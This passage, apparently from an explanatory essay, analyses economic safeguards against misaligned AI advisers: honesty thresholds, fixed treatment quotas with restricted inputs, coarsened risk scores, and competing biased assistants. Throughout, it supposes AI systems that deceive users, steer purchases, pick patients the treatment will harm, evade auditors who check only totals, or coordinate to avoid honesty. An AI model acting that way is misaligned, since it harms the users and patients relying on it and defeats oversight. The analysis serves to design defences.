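For a user who has no information of their own and only two options, the rule is all or nothing. Let G be the expected gain from buying after reports that favour it, and L the expected loss from buying after the others, each weighted by how often those reports occur. The user should follow the adviser if h is above

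max(L, G) / (L + G)

and ignore it if h is below. For the shopping user with a prior of 0.3 and an assistant that knows the truth, G is 0.3 and L is 0.7, so the threshold is 0.7. At that point, the 0.3 gained from honest advice 70% of the time exactly offsets the 0.7 lost to a hostile assistant that recommends only unsuitable products. Other users have different thresholds:

| User's prior | Honesty needed, assistant knows the truth | Honesty needed, assistant has the 75% test |
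|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.90 | advice never helps |
| 0.3 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| 0.499 | 0.501 | 0.502 |

With two states, the threshold can't be lower than 1/2, because an adviser that is dishonest half the time can cancel out its honest reports by reporting the opposite state when it is dishonest. The threshold can be lower with more states and more options. If exactly one of five equally likely products suits the user, and the assistant knows which, following its advice leads to the right choice with probability at least h, while guessing is right with probability 0.2, so the advice helps whenever h is above 0.2. Dworczak and Smolin prove that the threshold is never below 1 divided by the number of states.

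These rules limit the user's average loss but do little to limit steering. A shopping user who is 90% sure that the assistant is honest should follow it, and if it is dishonest, they will buy whenever it tells them to. Nearly undecided users, who were already the easiest to steer, should follow an assistant that is barely more likely to be honest than not. If h is the chance that a developer has trained a misaligned model, all the model's users would get bad advice together, so a limit on the average loss offers little reassurance.

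Nobody has a reliable way to estimate h. The trust region also applies to a reported probability, while a chatbot produces arguments. Software could show the doctor only the clipped number, but a doctor who has read a convincing argument for 99% may not act as if the probability were 76%.

### Fixing how many people to treat

In *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2026), the designer weighs the best case against the worst, without needing a probability that the AI is honest. The designer lets the AI choose whom to treat but controls how many people are treated. The designer also limits how far the AI's input data can raise or lower the probability that the treatment will help a given patient.

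We can scale the paper's main example to 900 patients, 400 of whom would benefit from treatment. Treating a patient is worth 1 if it helps and −1 if it doesn't, as with the purchase.

| Design | Patients treated | Total payoff, best case | Total payoff, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unrestricted data, AI chooses how many | up to the AI | +400 | −500 |
| Unrestricted data, fixed number | 400 | +400 | −400 |
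| Data that never put a patient's chance of benefit below 1/3, fixed number | 150 | +150 | −50 |

The best case assumes an aligned AI and data that are as useful as the restrictions allow. The worst case assumes a hostile AI and data that are as useful as possible for doing harm. If a designer puts a weight of 5/8 on the worst case, the third design scores −100 and the fourth scores +25, the highest score possible with that weight.

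Fixing the number does not by itself improve the trade-off between the AI's best-case benefit and its worst-case harm. With unrestricted data, each unit of best-case benefit comes with a unit of worst-case harm, so a designer who cares more about the worst case should not use the AI. Restricting the inputs improves the trade-off because the restriction can be one-sided. In this group, where the treatment fails more often than it helps, the restriction allows data that prove a patient will benefit but not data that prove a patient won't. An aligned AI uses the first kind of data to find patients to treat, while a hostile one would use the second to choose patients the treatment won't help. For a group in which most patients benefit, the restriction is reversed.

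Fudenberg and Liang also find that, with these payoffs, the first groups to hand over to the AI are those whose success rates are closest to 50%. In an example with success rates of 4/9, 7/10 and 1/10, an increasingly cautious designer takes back the decision for the 1/10 group first, then the 7/10 group, and finally the 4/9 group.

In the fourth design, a hostile AI can still arrange for 100 of the 150 treatments to fail, and in the third, all 400. It could also favour patients for reasons unrelated to their health, such as their insurer, and an auditor who checked only the totals would not notice. Even if the AI is aligned, the protection in the fourth design leaves 250 patients untreated who would have benefited.

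Still, fixing the number of treatments stops the AI from increasing how often people are treated, which no limit on information could do for nearly indifferent users. Like a bound based on a reference policy, it requires no assumption about how anyone reasons, partly because the AI in the model acts directly and has no user to persuade. When an AI only advises shoppers, a designer can fix the number of recommendations but not the number of purchases, and the sale-maximising rule meets a 60% quota on recommendations exactly. The input restrictions also bring back the problem of certifying a ceiling, because a capable model may infer the withheld information.

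### Replacing a score with a yes or no

Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025), in *Calibrated Coarsening*, assume that the AI is honest but that people misuse its advice. Their remedy is to show the user only whether a risk score is above a threshold, instead of the detailed score.

To find the threshold, they ask when someone who had only the AI's score would be indifferent. Approving a loan that the applicant will repay with probability p has an expected payoff of p × (gain from a repaid loan) − (1 − p) × (loss from a default), which is zero when

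p = loss / (gain + loss).

The threshold is 50% if the gain and the loss are equal, and 75% if a default costs three times as much as a repaid loan earns. This rule gives approximately the best single threshold if shifting it slightly would hardly change who follows the message, and if the cases in which people follow the message are similar to the rest.

Dreyfuss and Hoong tested this with 149 loan specialists, who had an average of 12 years' experience. Each judged 50 real loan applications, ten in each of five conditions. Every correct decision earned the same reward, 10 cents, so the theory predicted a threshold of 50.

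| What the specialists saw | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Application only | 67.8% |
| Application and full AI score | 69.8% |
| Application and whether the score was above 30 | 68.8% |
| Application and whether the score was above 50 | 73.8% |
| Application and whether the score was above 70 | 66.6% |

Approving everyone would have been right 66% of the time, and a Bayesian with the full score would have been right 82% of the time. The message with a threshold of 50 closed about a third of the gap between the specialists' accuracy with the full score and the Bayesian's. When the researchers adjusted for which applications people saw, the message's advantage over the full score fell from 4.0 to 2.9 percentage points but remained significant. Specialists took 42.6 seconds per application with this message, about 7% less than with the full score.

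The yes-or-no message is a garbling of the score, so by Blackwell's theorem a Bayesian would not decide better on average with the message than with the score. The specialists relied too much on their own reading of the application and too little on the AI. A score of 51 hardly influenced them, but "above 50" influenced them more because it also covers scores near 100. By Whitmeyer's theorem, almost any systematic updating error makes less information better in some decision problem, and lending seems to be such a problem for these specialists.

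It isn't clear how widely the result applies. Dreyfuss and Hoong report that Agarwal and colleagues found no benefit from coarsening in a fact-checking task. The loan experiment also favoured obeying the AI, because the specialists' own judgement added nothing to the AI's score. People may not choose the format that serves them best either. Among specialists who did best with one of the yes-or-no messages, half asked for the full score when they had a choice.

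Coarsening could backfire as a safeguard against a misaligned assistant, because it worked here by making people follow the AI more often. An honest AI would be right 82% of the time, and one that reversed every answer would be right 18% of the time. By this estimate, always following the AI would beat the loan specialists' unaided accuracy of 67.8% only if the probability that it is honest is above 0.78.

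### Several assistants with different aims

A user who can't find an aligned assistant might consult several misaligned ones. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, show that this can work if the assistants' biases offset each other. They require that some weighted average of the assistants' payoffs, plus a constant, be within ε of the user's payoff for every action in every state. This means that, apart from the constant, the user's payoff is close to the *convex hull* of the assistants' payoffs, which is the set of all their weighted averages.

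For example, suppose two manufacturers each offer an assistant whose payoff is the user's payoff, plus 0.3 if the user picks that manufacturer's brand. If the user has to pick one of the two brands, the average of the assistants' payoffs is always the user's payoff plus 0.15, so ε is 0. If the user can also buy nothing, averaging still cancels the preferences between brands but leaves a preference of 0.15 for buying, and the best constant leaves ε at 0.075.

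In the basic model, each assistant commits to a way of answering, and the user sees all of these and responds optimally. The assistants are in a *Nash equilibrium* if none could do better by changing only its own way of answering. Collina and colleagues prove that in every such equilibrium, the user's payoff is at most 2ε below the payoff available from a perfectly aligned assistant. In the example with the option of buying nothing, that shortfall is at most 0.15.

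In the proof, one assistant switches to the answers an aligned assistant would give. The user can ignore the other assistants, so they do at least as well as with an aligned assistant. If those answers reveal the user's best action, the outcome is the same whichever assistant switches. In equilibrium, no assistant would gain by switching, so each one's equilibrium payoff is at least its payoff from this outcome. The same is true of the weighted average of their payoffs. Apart from the constant, which cancels, this average is within ε of the user's payoff at both outcomes. The user's equilibrium payoff is therefore at most 2ε below the payoff with an aligned assistant.

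This argument requires a user who knows how every assistant answers and notices when one becomes honest. The user who mistook constant recommendations for test results would not notice, so an assistant would have little reason to compete on honesty. In another version, the user evaluates each assistant, then deals only with the best one. The 2ε guarantee still holds, even if an aligned assistant couldn't fully reveal the best action. This version seems more realistic for a company choosing a supplier than for a person making a one-time, unfamiliar purchase.

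In a third version, the user honestly reports their beliefs in each round but chooses imperfectly, by quantal response. The guarantee requires that the user's and the assistants' information overlap in a particular way, and its constants are very large. With two actions, payoffs between 0 and 1 and λ = 5, the randomness in the user's choices can lower their expected payoff by up to 0.14. Another term in the error bound, for errors in the user's estimates, falls below 0.1 only after more than 10²³ rounds of conversation. The true error may be much smaller, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that for any conversation short enough for a person to have.

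The assistants' biases also have to differ. If every shop's assistant gains only from a sale, no weighted average of their payoffs depends on whether the product suits the user, so adding more shops doesn't help. Collina and colleagues suggest that the condition could hold if developers all try to match the user's payoff but make random errors, which would tend to average out across many models. Errors from shared training data or methods would not average out. Assistants could also coordinate to avoid competing on honesty. The theorem doesn't cover this because it applies only to one assistant changing its answers at a time.

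One experiment tested the convex-hull condition by comparing language models' scores under 100 variants of a prompt with a target. The best weighted average of the scores had a mean squared error about 52% lower than the best single variant on ethical judgements and about 71% lower on film ratings. Combinations of nine language models also matched people's answers to opinion surveys better than any single model did. These results are encouraging, but rewording a prompt provides little evidence about whether competing companies' models have independent biases. The theorem also requires a small error for every action and state, and the average error can be low even if the error is large in cases where an assistant has something to sell.

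### What each safeguard asks and gives up

| Safeguard | What it assumes about the user | What it limits | Useful advice it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust region | Can estimate how likely the adviser is to be honest and how well informed it is, and keeps to the rule | Average loss from dishonest advice | Strong but honest reports, or all advice if honesty is too unlikely |
| Fixed treatment shares with restricted inputs | Nothing, as long as the designer controls the decisions | How many people get the treatment, and how badly the AI can choose them | Evidence that would improve the choice, and treatment for some who would benefit |
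| Calibrated coarsening | Makes errors that a simpler message reduces | Misuse of honest advice | The difference between a borderline score and a decisive one |
| Competing assistants | Knows how each assistant answers, or can evaluate them reliably | Shortfall from what an aligned assistant would provide | None in principle, but the user may lose up to 2ε |

A hospital or a bank could both clip extreme reports and fix how many people to treat or how many loans to approve. Adding coarsening would be riskier, because coarsening encourages people to follow the AI while a trust region limits how far they do so. The right balance between the two depends on the probability that the AI is honest, which is unknown.

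An individual shopper has fewer options. Nobody can set a quota for a single purchase, a yes-or-no message still allows a sale 60% of the time, and shops that all want a sale don't correct one another. The shopper is left with the all-or-nothing rule, which at a prior of 0.3 means ignoring even a perfectly informed assistant unless it is at least 70% likely to be honest.
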